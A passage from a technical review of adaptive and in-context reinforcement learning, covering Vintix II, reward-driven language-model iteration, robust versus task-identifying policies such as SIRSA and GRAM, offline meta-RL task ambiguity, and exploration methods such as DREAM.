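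| CityLearn | Energy use in buildings | 20 | 106.7 | Later months |
| ControlGym | Aircraft, cables and other physical systems | 9 | 100.0 | Other systems of similar kinds |
| HumEnv | A humanoid body | 12 | 36.0 | Other poses and movements |
| MuJoCo | Simple simulated robots | 11 | 100.0 | Changed gravity or viscosity |
| SinerGym | Heating and cooling | 22 | 30.9 | The same buildings in mixed weather |
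| MetaDrive | A car | 17 | 102.6 | Other road layouts |

For each task, Polubarov and colleagues obtained a demonstrator, usually a policy trained on that task alone. They added varying amounts of noise to its actions so that the data would include bad behaviour, then labelled every state with the action the demonstrator would have taken. Each demonstrator had information about its task from the start, so these data violate the fourth condition of the posterior-sampling theorem.

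Because the domains differ in their observations and actions, each group of tasks with the same format has its own small input and output networks around the shared transformer. The transformer has no positional encoding and can take in up to 4,096 transitions, which are shuffled during training.

The output network had to handle continuous actions. A car in front of an obstacle can steer left or right, and a standard Gaussian output would centre on the average and drive straight on. Polubarov and colleagues used flow matching instead, which turns random noise into an action step by step. Training draws a noise vector x₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, takes the point x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t a* on the line from the noise to the correct action, and reduces

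‖ v(h, x_t, t) − (a* − x₀) ‖²

where h is the transformer's output and v is the predicted direction of travel. At test time, the model starts from fresh noise and follows v, so different starting points can lead to different good actions.

Scores are scaled so that random actions get 0% and the demonstrator gets 100%. With a prompt of 2,500 demonstrator transitions, Vintix II scored 102% on the held-out tasks in MetaDrive, 100% in ControlGym, 92% in SinerGym and 78% in CityLearn. Polubarov and colleagues list no other domain above 75%, and the held-out tasks in these four closely resemble the training tasks. Vintix II's return was higher than the first Vintix's by 63% in Meta-World, 17% in Bi-DexHands and 4% in MuJoCo. In Meta-World it also scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, a model that retrieves relevant demonstrations as it acts.

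Vintix II did about as well from an empty history as with a prompt in eight of the ten domains. It did worse without a prompt in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, where the held-out tasks call for different manipulation skills. Polubarov and colleagues cite earlier arguments that an agent can't be expected to adapt to new Meta-World tasks without extra information, and they point out that Bi-DexHands has more joints to control and fewer training tasks. One of the five held-out Bi-DexHands tasks also had a format that no training task shared, so they gave that task a score of 0.

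The result in the other eight domains may mean that the model identifies the task quickly from its own actions, or that the held-out tasks need little identification. On the training tasks, the model was close to the demonstrator from the first episode in four domains, and a prompt raised the average score across all ten domains by only 4.1%. This suggests that many of the tasks are easy to recognise or have similar solutions. Familiar Meta-World tasks with the goal in a new place are a better test of adaptation. On these, the model scored 85% from an empty history, 3% above REGENT with 100 expert episodes.

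Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge three limits:

- **Too little data.** The model has fewer training transitions than parameters, while studies of language models recommend about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, Vintix II would need roughly 26 times as much data.
- **Weak exploration.** The model is better at exploiting a prompt than at gathering information for itself.
- **Fixed formats.** It cannot move to an entirely new domain, because the input and output networks for that domain would not exist.

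They also left out RL² and AMAGO because those methods train through live interaction, so the results do not show whether DPT beats reinforcement learning at this scale.

### Language models that improve from rewards

The models above learned to adapt from data about control tasks. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) tests whether general language models can adapt without such training. After each attempt at a task, the language model receives a numerical reward. The next prompt contains the task, all earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best attempts so far.

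In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 (2025) both to solve the puzzles and to score how promising each step looked, so the rewards contained no outside information. After 50 rounds, this method solved 90% of 100 puzzles. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though the experimenters picked out the correct answers, and two methods that have the model criticise its own work in words solved 47% and 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments that provides its own rewards, the method scored about 20% higher than the alternatives.

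Two checks suggest that the rewards matter. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. They also asked models to write abstracts for papers published after the models' training data ended, and rewarded overlap with the real abstract. Scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while those of the other methods soon levelled off. The models could not have known these abstracts, so the improvement must have come from the rewards.

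The advantage was smaller in competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, solved 47% of problems from the AIME contest with this method, compared with 43% for self-criticism and 23% for a single attempt. When the model's reasoning mode was on, self-criticism did better, solving 83% compared with 80%. Phi-4, a smaller model, did no better with rewards than with the best form of self-criticism on either of the two contests.

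These tasks also differ from the hidden-parameter problems in the rest of the field. The language model reads a full description of the task and the reward scores its answers, whereas a robot on an unfamiliar floor must use its history to work out which task it is in. Song and colleagues note that in earlier studies of bandit problems, which also have hidden parameters, language models often needed artificial help and still fell short of standard algorithms.

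## When one cautious policy is enough and when the task must be identified

Identifying the environment is better than using one cautious policy everywhere only if the environments require different actions. Knowing a pole's length, for example, does not help an agent that balances every pole in the same way. The agent must also be able to detect the difference early enough to use it, without losing too much reward in the process.

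### The price of testing

Suppose testing the floor lowers the robot's return by c instead of 1. A robot that tests first earns 10 − c on a dry floor and 4 − c on ice, or 8.8 − c on average. Whether it should test depends on both c and the score.

| Score | Best policy without a test | Result of testing | Testing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 6 (always run) | 8.8 − c | c is below 2.8 |
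| Largest regret | 4.2 (run in 30% of episodes, otherwise walk) | c | c is below 4.2 |
| Worst-case return | 4 (always walk) | 4 − c | never |

Testing never raises the worst-case return here because the worst case is ice, where walking is already the best action. Suppose instead that the robot's steering is wired either normally or in reverse for the whole episode, and that the right command earns 10 and the wrong one −10. Without a test, the best worst-case expected return is 0, which the robot gets by choosing at random. A test raises this to 10 − c, so testing is better whenever c is below 10. A cautious policy can therefore ignore which task it is in if some action is safe in every task, but not if every action is badly wrong in at least one.

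The average return also depends on the probability p that the floor is dry. Running averages 20p − 10, walking 4, and testing 4 + 6p − c. Testing beats walking when c is below 6p, and beats running when c is below 14(1 − p). Testing is worthwhile over the widest range of c at p = 0.7, where running and walking average the same and testing beats both if c is below 4.2. When p is close to 0 or 1, a test adds almost no information, so it is worthwhile only if c is very small.

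The limit of 4.2 matches the regret limit in the table. Minimising the largest regret amounts to playing against an opponent who picks the prior that makes the agent's average regret as high as possible, and on this floor that opponent would pick p = 0.7. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents that prepare for the worst prior in this way were much more robust than agents that adapt optimally under commonly used priors.

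A separate test of the surface is still worth at most 2.8 when the robot stays on the same floor for many episodes, because running also reveals the surface. A robot that runs in the first episode loses 2.8 on average compared with one that already knows the surface, and loses nothing in later episodes.

A test can also give the wrong result. If it lowers the return by 1 and is right with probability q, a robot that acts on its result averages 0.2 + 7.6q, which beats running only when q is above about 0.76. At q = 0.9 the average is 7.04, but the return on ice falls from 3 to 1.6 because the robot still runs on ice one time in ten. The result must also arrive early enough to use. Jeen notes that UP-OSI, which estimates the task parameters from recent transitions, can adapt within its first episode only if the history it needs is shorter than the episode.

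### Parameters that the history cannot reveal

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) built a task with one parameter that is easy to identify and one that is hard. A simulated robot arm has to push a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes every size. An episode lasts 50 steps, which is enough time to try only one box. The arm can learn how far it moves for a given command after a few actions, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying a box, when it is too late to switch to the other.

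Under their definition, a task parameter θ is non-identifiable from the history if some other value θ′ would have produced the same distribution of histories under the same policy. Identifiability therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment. For example, if walking produces the same observations on dry floors and ice, a robot that only walks will never learn which floor it is on, but it would find out immediately by running.

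A second definition measures how much the confusion matters:

D(θ) = max over θ′ of [ return of θ's best policy in θ − return of θ′'s best policy in θ ]

Here θ′ ranges over the values that the agent cannot distinguish from θ using its history. In the floor example without a test, the gaps are the regrets of running on ice (14) and walking on a dry floor (6). If the gap is small, the agent can ignore the parameter. If the gap is large and the agent can infer θ from its history, it should do so. Caution is most useful when the gap is large and the agent cannot find out θ.

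### SIRSA: identification combined with caution

Real tasks can contain all of these kinds of parameter at once, so Xie and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called SIRSA (System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation). It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an uncertainty set that someone supplies, which consists of a centre μ and a width σ for each parameter.
2. At each step, four networks read the current set and the recent history, and each predicts the true parameters. The mean of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.
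3. The policy receives the state and the current set. It trains to maximise the CVaR of the return, the average over the worst fraction α of the environments in the set, as in EPOpt.

The algorithm estimates the CVaR by drawing 50 parameter values from the set. A value network rates the policy's action under each value, and training adjusts the policy to raise the lowest ratings. The policy can act on the parameter estimate when the set is narrow, because the worst fraction then differs little from the rest, but it has to be cautious when the set is wide. Training starts with the average return and switches to the CVaR later, halfway through in most tasks.

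The method needs the true parameters during training, because the four networks learn to predict them and the value network takes them as input. Xie and colleagues suggest learning a representation without labels to avoid this.

The width is also a questionable measure of the agent's uncertainty. Each network learns to minimise its squared error, so when the history contains no information about a peg's size, the best prediction is the centre of the starting set. Four perfectly trained networks would all predict that centre, and the width would shrink to zero with the size still unknown. The method therefore relies on imperfect training to make the networks disagree.

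Xie and colleagues first compared the two approaches separately on a point-mass task, in which an agent has to pass closely around a roundabout without touching it. In one version, only the roundabout's size is uncertain, and the agent cannot measure it without contact, which lowers the reward. In the other, only the agent's speed is uncertain, and a single step reveals it. The identification error was 0.071 for size and 0.035 for speed.

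System identification (here the same method with the ordinary average objective) had a better worst-case return than Set-EPOpt when speed was uncertain. Set-EPOpt, which runs EPOpt with the starting set as an extra input, did better when size was uncertain. In the full task, where both were uncertain, the system identification policy tended to cut corners and hit the roundabout. Set-EPOpt always steered around the largest roundabout in the set, even when the real one was small.

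The peg-task evaluation used 20 new uncertainty sets and measured the lowest and average return across 50 environments drawn from each. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Method | What the policy receives besides the state | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | Nothing | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Set-EPOpt | The starting set | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| System identification | The updated set | 73.7 | 101.3 |
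| SIRSA | The updated set, with the CVaR objective | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Known parameters | The true values | 78.2 | 122.0 |

Most of the improvement over EPOpt comes from the starting set. Set-EPOpt's worst-case return is 27 points higher than EPOpt's, and SIRSA's is another 13 points higher. EPOpt has to handle every peg and arm in the training range, while the other methods are given a narrower set of possible pegs and arms at the start of each episode. In practice someone would have to provide that set.

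The evidence for adding caution to identification comes mostly from this one task. With α = 1, where the CVaR is just the average, SIRSA scored 73.5, almost the same as system identification. Lowering α to 0.5 raised the score to 83.4. The standard errors are about 4.5, so the gain is probably real but not certain. In the two walking-robot tasks, SIRSA did best at α = 1, so caution cannot explain its lead there. Xie and colleagues also tried four values of α and reported the best, an advantage the identification baseline did not have.

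Two further tests gave the agent wrong or outdated information. In the first, the true parameters lay outside the starting set by 25% to 100% of its width. Set-EPOpt's performance fell quickly as the distance grew. SIRSA and system identification declined more slowly, because the history can move their estimate out of the starting set. In the second, the parameters of a simulated running robot changed every 50 steps of a 500-step episode. SIRSA averaged 4,913, compared with 4,336 for Set-EPOpt and 4,277 for system identification. A simple baseline that drew five parameter values from the starting set and averaged the actions for those values scored 4,698 without identifying the parameters.

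Xie and colleagues tested only parameters that the agent could identify in one step or not at all. They leave to future work the intermediate case, where the agent must give up some reward to identify the parameter, as with the surface of the example floor.

### Caution as a fallback

SIRSA expresses its doubt as a range of parameter values, which helps only if the developer has listed the right parameters. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, use a broader kind of doubt, about whether the history looks like anything from training. They trained one policy for a four-legged robot in two modes:

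- **Adaptive mode.** The policy receives a vector z computed from the true friction, load and motor strength.
- **Cautious mode.** The policy receives z = 0, while an adversary of the kind used in RARL pushes the robot.

Another network then learns to estimate z from the last 16 steps. It also takes a random input, and the algorithm runs it with eight different random inputs at a time. Training teaches the network to give the same answer whatever the random input, so its answers agree on familiar histories and spread out on unfamiliar ones. The robot uses

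z = w × (mean estimate), where w = exp(−β × (variance − δ)) and w = 1 if the variance is below δ

so a large spread moves z towards 0 and the robot towards its cautious behaviour.

On simulated floors within the training range, identification alone scored 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, domain randomisation 0.93, GRAM 0.92 and adversarial training alone 0.87. Caution lowered the score, but identification added almost nothing to plain domain randomisation. The ranking also depended on the range of loads used in training. With a 9 kg load, adversarial training beat identification when that range went up to 3 kg, but lost to it when the range went up to 9 kg.

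### An early comparison of the approaches

In 2018, Packer and colleagues compared a robust and an adaptive method with ordinary training, and neither reliably beat it. They used four classic control problems, including cartpole, and two simulated robots. Each had three versions, with fixed, moderately varied or extreme physics. An agent succeeded if it reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres.

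They trained EPOpt and RL² on top of two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. The table gives success rates averaged over the six problems. "Fixed" means training and testing in the fixed version, and "interpolation" means training and testing with moderate variation. "Extrapolation" combines three tests in which the test physics varied more than the training physics.

| Method | Network | Fixed | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
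|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27% | 41% | 22% |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22% | 30% | 21% |

EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score, but its gains came from the three problems with continuous actions, and it did worse than PPO on the other three. EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn at all. RL² was worse than plain A2C on every measure. When trained with A2C, it did well on one problem, balancing a pendulum, where it had almost 100% success in interpolation and 82% in extrapolation.

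These figures are weak evidence about adaptive policies today, because RL² often failed even in the fixed version, where there is nothing to adapt to. The recurrent network had a single layer of 256 memory units, and plain PPO could not train it either. Training was also short, at 15,000 episodes per method, or at most 3 million steps on cartpole. The RL² agents that Laskin and colleagues later used as a benchmark trained for a billion steps.

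Recurrent networks can do as well as transformers when a policy must adapt to the system it controls. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026), policies read a short record of how a mechanical system, such as a double pendulum, moved with no torque applied, and then had to control it. On systems like those in training, a recurrent network matched or beat a transformer whenever the record was longer than one step. The transformer did better only on unfamiliar systems, and only when the record had at least 50 steps.

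### Whether randomised physics tests identification at all

The success of plain A2C has another possible explanation, which has nothing to do with how well RL² trained. A policy without memory solved three quarters of the varied problems, so there may have been little for an adaptive method to gain. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a way to check this before training anything. Their measure, predictive headroom, is the amount that knowing θ would improve a prediction of the next state, beyond what the current state and action already reveal:

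headroom = E[ KL( T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ] = I(θ; s′ | s, a)

T_θ is the transition function of the true environment. T̄ is the best prediction of the next state without knowing θ. It averages the transition functions, weighting each by the probability of its θ given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The expectation is over the states and actions the agent visits. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between θ and the next state, given the current state and action.

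Suppose a push moves a robot 1 metre on a dry floor and 3 metres on ice, and one floor in five is icy. At the start, the best prediction without θ gives the two distances probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 on a dry floor and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 on ice, so the headroom is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. If every episode starts from the same spot, the robot's position after the first push shows which floor it is on, even to a policy without memory. The headroom is then 0, although the floor is still not observed directly and the physics of the two floors differs as much as before.

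Smirnov and colleagues measured this in three simulated environments with known physics:

- **Wind.** An agent moves around a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it in a fixed direction.
- **Resistance.** In the same grid, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9.
- **Attractor.** One of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point.

The headroom was compared with two reference values that keep the original probability of each θ and ignore what the state reveals about it. One uses a fixed set of states and actions, and the other uses those the agent visited.

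| Environment | Fixed states, original odds of θ | Visited states, original odds of θ | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three, for different reasons. In Resistance, environments with different failure rates produce similar transitions, so there is little to learn. In Wind and Attractor, the physics differs a great deal, but the state reveals θ because an agent in a steady wind ends up on the downwind side. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the Wind agent to a random place every 10 steps, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Moving it every 2 steps raised the headroom to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting the position alone raised the headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the speed still revealed θ. Resetting both position and speed raised it to 0.473.

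They warn that varying a simulator's physics does not by itself test task inference, and that widening the parameter range does not reliably fix this. If an explicit task encoder adds little to a benchmark score, the encoder may be poor or the benchmark may leave no room for improvement. They recommend reporting this headroom alongside the randomised parameters. The same doubt applies to the nearly equal scores that Röder and colleagues found within the training range.

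Identification can still help when headroom is low. Smirnov and colleagues collected their data with random actions and trained no policies, and a trained policy would visit different states. On the example floor, a robot that always walks would have zero headroom if walking feels the same on both surfaces, but it would gain 3.8 points on average from testing the floor. High headroom does not guarantee a benefit either, because headroom measures prediction, not control.

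### Tasks that no single policy can solve

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues studied tasks in which a policy that ignores θ must fail. Their Actuator Inversion Benchmark includes environments where a hidden switch reverses the effect of every action or swaps two control channels. It also includes environments that vary only ordinary quantities such as mass, gravity and friction.

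They call a family of environments non-overlapping if every policy that sees only the current state has a regret of at least some fixed ε > 0 in at least one environment. They also prove a bound for the reversed case. Let J₊ be a policy's return with normal wiring and J₋ its return with reversed wiring, and let −π be the policy that takes the opposite of each of π's actions. Running π with reversed wiring is the same as running −π with normal wiring, so

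average return of π = ½ [J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½ [J₊(π) + J₊(−π)]

If a policy and its opposite can never both do well, so that the two returns in the last bracket sum to at most 2Δ, then no policy of this kind can average more than Δ. In goal-reaching tasks, one of the two policies will usually move away from the goal.

The table shows results for five methods on new parameter values, both inside and outside the training range. Scores are scaled so that 1 is roughly the best possible return. Domain randomisation here has no memory. AMAGO-2 learns from its own history with a recurrent network, which did better than a transformer in Benad and colleagues' tests. The plain encoder learns a task vector by predicting the next state. Benad and colleagues' own method, DMA*-SH, feeds such a vector to a hypernetwork, which outputs some of the policy's weights.

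| Method | Overlapping, inside range | Non-overlapping, inside range | Overlapping, outside range | Non-overlapping, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| True parameters as input | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| AMAGO-2 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Plain encoder | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| DMA*-SH | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

On the overlapping tasks, even a policy that received the true parameters did no better than domain randomisation inside the training range. On the non-overlapping tasks, it did almost twice as well. In DI, a simple control task, domain randomisation scored 69 when mass and friction varied (overlapping) and 16 when mass and the direction of the actions varied (non-overlapping). DMA*-SH scored 77 and 76 on the same two tasks.

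Outside the training range, DMA*-SH beat domain randomisation by 58.1% overall, by 7.3% on overlapping tasks and by 97.3% on non-overlapping ones. Much of this gain comes simply from having a memory. The overall scores were 0.43 for domain randomisation, 0.61 for AMAGO-2, which is history-based, and 0.68 for DMA*-SH, so AMAGO-2 achieved 0.18 of the 0.25 improvement. However, AMAGO-2 is not an exact control because it has many more parameters and a different training algorithm.

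Benad and colleagues sorted the environments into the two groups partly by how well policies without task information did on them, so a large gap on the non-overlapping group is less surprising. The DI comparison does not have this problem, because the reversed actions there follow from how they built the task.

Their benchmark includes no worst-case method, and as of December 2026 no study appears to have tested worst-case training, an inferred task representation and an in-context transformer on the same tasks. Queeney and colleagues included the first two, and Benad and colleagues compared inferred representations with a recurrent in-context agent. Packer and colleagues compared EPOpt with RL², before in-context transformer policies existed. The bound for reversed actions settles one part of the missing comparison. A policy's return under the worse of two wirings cannot exceed its average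 over both, so a worst-case policy without memory also cannot score more than Δ.

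## Where the identifying data come from

An adaptive policy needs transitions that reveal the task. Someone else can supply them as a prompt, or the agent can collect them itself, either in an exploration episode that does not count towards its score or while it is earning reward.

A prompt doesn't lower the agent's return, but it requires somebody to have already acted in the new environment. That is plausible when the agent replaces an older controller that kept logs, and less so for a robot entering an unfamiliar building. The prompt must also contain behaviour that identifies the environment. On the example floor, a recording of walking may not reveal the surface. An exploration episode needs no earlier recording, but somebody has to let the robot experiment without penalty. A policy that explores while it earns reward needs neither a recording nor a separate episode, but it is harder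 to train. Vintix II, for instance, did worse without a prompt in two of its ten domains.

Many methods also train on data from one source and rely on data from another at test time. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which a transformer trains on trajectories collected by arbitrary policies in each training task. In a new task, the transformer's prompt starts empty and fills with the transformer's own interactions.

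### Recognising the explorer instead of the task

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a reward of 1 at the left end in task A and at the right end in task B. A developer trains an ordinary agent on each task and records the trained agents. Every recording shows the agent receiving a reward of 1, after walking left in task A or right in task B.

A task encoder cannot learn the difference between A and B from these data. If it is trained by prediction, the rule "both ends give a reward of 1" predicts every recorded reward, so the encoder does not need to represent the task at all. If it is trained to tell the two sets of recordings apart, it can do so from the direction of the walk alone. Suppose the adaptive agent is in task B, walks left and gets no reward. The goal must be on the right, but an encoder that relies on direction identifies the task as A.

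Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem MDP ambiguity. They define data from two tasks as ambiguous if a single MDP could have produced both datasets under two different policies. In the corridor, that MDP has rewards at both ends. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the definition already assumes unlimited data. An agent that trains by live interaction can avoid the problem, since it can walk left in task B and see that there is no reward.

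They also give a sufficient condition for data to be identifiable. For every pair of tasks, some state and action must occur in both datasets and have a different reward or next-state distribution in each. A single MDP could not have produced both datasets, because it has only one reward and one next-state distribution for each state and action.

This condition suggests two remedies:

- **Policy replaying.** The developer runs every task's agent in every other task, so that all the datasets come from the same mixture of policies. This works for any kind of difference between tasks, but it requires new data.
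- **Reward relabelling.** If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and the developer knows the training tasks' reward functions, no new data are necessary. The developer copies trajectories from one task into another and recalculates the rewards.

In the corridor, relabelling adds a leftward walk with a reward of 0 to task B's data, and a rightward walk with a reward of 0 to task A's. Reaching the left end now earns a reward of 1 in task A's data and 0 in task B's, so the encoder has to use the reward to tell the tasks apart. Relabelling cannot help when the physics differs between tasks. If a robot must insert a peg and the position of the hole varies, nobody can calculate what would have happened at a position the robot never tried.

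Dorfman and colleagues tested both remedies on seven problems, using a version of VariBAD that learns from recorded data. In four of them, such as finding a goal hidden on a semicircle, each training agent saw only its own goal or exit, and the method did poorly without the remedies. The remedies made little difference in the other three, where the tasks differ in almost every transition. On the semicircle, the agent trained without relabelling inferred that the goal was at the first point it reached on the arc. With relabelling, the agent searched along the arc in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, although the agents in the training data had learned only to go to their own goals. It also beat PEARL, which trained by live interaction but explores by posterior sampling.

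More varied recordings also gave higher returns. In a version with a simulated four-legged robot, the average return was 172 when the training agents had started from positions all over the area, and 99 when they had always started from the same place. Adding CQL, an algorithm designed for learning from recorded data, raised these returns only to 176 and 112.

### Histories unlike those in training

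Data can satisfy the condition and still mislead an encoder. Suppose that the recorded agents occasionally wander, so that each walks to its own goal 99% of the time and to the other end 1% of the time. Suppose also that the reward sensor is right 90% of the time. Both ends now occur in both datasets, so the data are identifiable. By Bayes' rule, with A and B equally likely beforehand,

p(task | history) ∝ p(recorded agent acts this way in this task) × p(outcome | actions, task)

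The adaptive agent walks left and its sensor reports no reward. Multiplying the probabilities of the action and the sensor reading gives 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for task A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for task B, so the encoder that fits its training data best gives task A a probability of 92%. This is correct for the recorded agents, which nearly always knew where to go, but wrong for the adaptive agent, which guessed its direction.

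Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument against most in-context methods that train on recorded data. Their method, BATI, uses a model of the environment instead of a learned encoder that approximates the posterior. It picks the task representation under which the observed outcomes are most likely, whatever policy chose the actions. In the corridor this leaves 0.1 for task A and 0.9 for task B, so the agent correctly turns round. On simulated robots, BATI outperformed other methods when the histories differed from those in training, even when the environment was very noisy.

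BATI uses only outcomes to infer the task, so when a prompt comes from an expert, it doesn't use the expert's actions, which are good evidence about the task. It also cannot resolve ambiguity in the data, because a model trained without data from the left end in task B has no basis for predicting the reward there.

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) measured the effect of this mismatch by testing each encoder on histories from a policy trained on a different task. All the methods did worse than on familiar histories. Two earlier encoders, Offline PEARL and FOCAL, almost failed to identify the task in Half-Cheetah-Vel, where a simulated runner must reach a hidden target speed. The paper's own method, CORRO, degraded much less. Dorfman and colleagues had listed this problem among those where ambiguity should not arise, so an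 encoder can fail even when the data contain enough information to identify the task.

Another remedy is to keep the encoder but change its training. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* aims to make the task vector as independent as possible of the policy that collected the data, by approximately minimising the mutual information between the two. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal with a world model in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*. They note that the mismatch is worse when rewards are sparse, because few transitions then identify the task.

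### Why imitating the best action teaches little exploration

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer has a related weakness. Its training labels never include an action that only gathers information, so its exploration comes entirely from uncertainty about which label is right. If the training data make the label too easy to guess, the model loses that uncertainty and stops exploring.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, studied this on bandits with three levers, where each lever's average reward lies between 0 and 1. They built two training sets:

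- **"Ideal" data.** The recorded policy picks the best lever 20% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so the best lever gets about 47% of all pulls. The variance of the rewards ranges from 0.1 to 1.
- **"Tricky" data.** The recorded policy picks the best lever 80% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so the best lever gets about 87% of all pulls. The variance is always 0.1.

In the tricky data, the best lever is pulled most often, so a transformer can identify it by counting pulls and ignoring the rewards. In a new bandit, the transformer chooses the pulls itself, so the same rule would make it settle on whichever lever it tried first.

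Yang and Chen's method adds a second transformer, which reads the history and predicts the average reward of each lever. The policy receives these predictions as an extra input, and its loss becomes

− log π(a* | history) − λ × sum over levers a of π(a | history) × (prediction error for a)²

The second term is a curiosity bonus for choosing levers whose reward is hard to predict. If the predictor is as accurate as the history allows, its expected squared error on a lever equals the remaining variance in the belief about that lever's average reward. The bonus therefore favours the levers whose average rewards are most uncertain given the history, much as UCB does.

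Each policy ran on 1,000 new bandits at each noise level. As the rewards became noisier, regret rose more slowly with the bonus than without it, and the improvement was larger for policies trained on the tricky data. The advantage shrank at the highest noise levels, until the two methods had about the same regret. Values of λ between 100 and 500 worked well, but much larger ones made the policy neglect good levers and sometimes kept training from converging.

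The second transformer roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The method also uses each lever's true average reward, though the average observed in each recorded episode worked about as well. Yang and Chen present the method as a partial fix because the bonus cannot make up for data that lack variety.

### Learning to explore and to exploit together

RL² and VariBAD can in principle learn the best way to explore, because they maximise reward over the whole trial. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, explain why they often fail to. Exploration increases reward only if the agent already knows how to use what it finds, but the agent cannot learn to use information it has not yet found. A robot cook, for example, has no reason to look in the cupboards until it can cook with the contents,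 and cannot practise cooking until it has found the ingredients.

They illustrate this with a problem in which each episode is a single action. Only one action in the first episode reveals the task, which determines which action earns a reward of 1 in the second. At the start of training, the agent takes the revealing action but hasn't yet learned to use the information, so it earns nothing and gives the action a low value. It then tries that action only when it explores. With 8 actions and random exploration in 10% of episodes, that is about once in 80 episodes, which leaves few chances to learn how to use the information.

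Their method, DREAM, separates the two kinds of learning. It needs a label for each training task, but only an arbitrary serial number, not the value of θ. Each training trial has two parts:

1. **Exploitation.** An encoder turns the serial number into a vector z, and a policy learns to do the task with z as input. A penalty on the information in z pushes the encoder to drop everything that does not raise the return, such as the colour of the walls.
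2. **Exploration.** A second policy acts in an unscored episode and learns to gather the information in z. Its reward at each step is log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c, where q is a network that estimates z from the history and c is a small penalty for taking time.

A new task has no meaningful identifier, so the exploration policy acts first, q estimates z from the resulting data, and the exploitation policy uses the estimate.

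On the example floor, z would record whether the surface is dry or icy. Testing the floor would earn an average exploration reward of 0.50 before the penalty c, the same as the headroom of the first push in the earlier example. DREAM can learn to gather this information before the robot can use it well. However, running reveals the surface just as well, so DREAM does not favour the test, even though running on ice returns −10. The exploration reward does not include the task return from exploring, which makes sense only if the first episode's return doesn't count.

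Liu and colleagues prove that in a simple setting of this kind DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. They also tested it on three harder problems, each with one exploration episode and one scored episode:

- **Buses.** The agent must reach one of four places in a grid world, and coloured buses go to different places in different tasks. DREAM learned to ride the useful buses, or to read a map when there was one, and then took the right bus to its goal. Two methods that learn exploration and exploitation together did no better than an agent that never explored. When the penalty on z was removed, DREAM wasted its exploration on grey buses that were never useful.
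- **Cooking.** The agent must find out which ingredients are in which fridges. DREAM came close to the best possible return, including on the one arrangement in 64 that training had left out. The return of an RL² variant was 3.8 times lower.
- **A sign in a 3D room.** The agent sees camera images and has to walk round a barrier to read which colour of object to collect. Only DREAM learned to read the sign.

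Posterior sampling did badly on the bus problems even when Liu and colleagues gave it the exact posterior and the best policy for every task. It guesses which bus leads to the goal and rides that one, so it never looks at the map. The experiments used only three training runs per method. Liu and colleagues designed the problems to require exploration because in popular benchmarks such as Half-Cheetah-Vel, trying one target speed after another is already the best way to explore.

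### Exploring with a behavioural foundation model

When only the reward is new, the agent may not need to learn exploration. Forward-backward representations and similar methods, known as behavioural foundation models, already provide a policy for every vector z, but finding the right z usually takes thousands of states labelled with the new reward. Collecting that many labels is impractical if, for example, the reward is a person's reaction to what a robot does.

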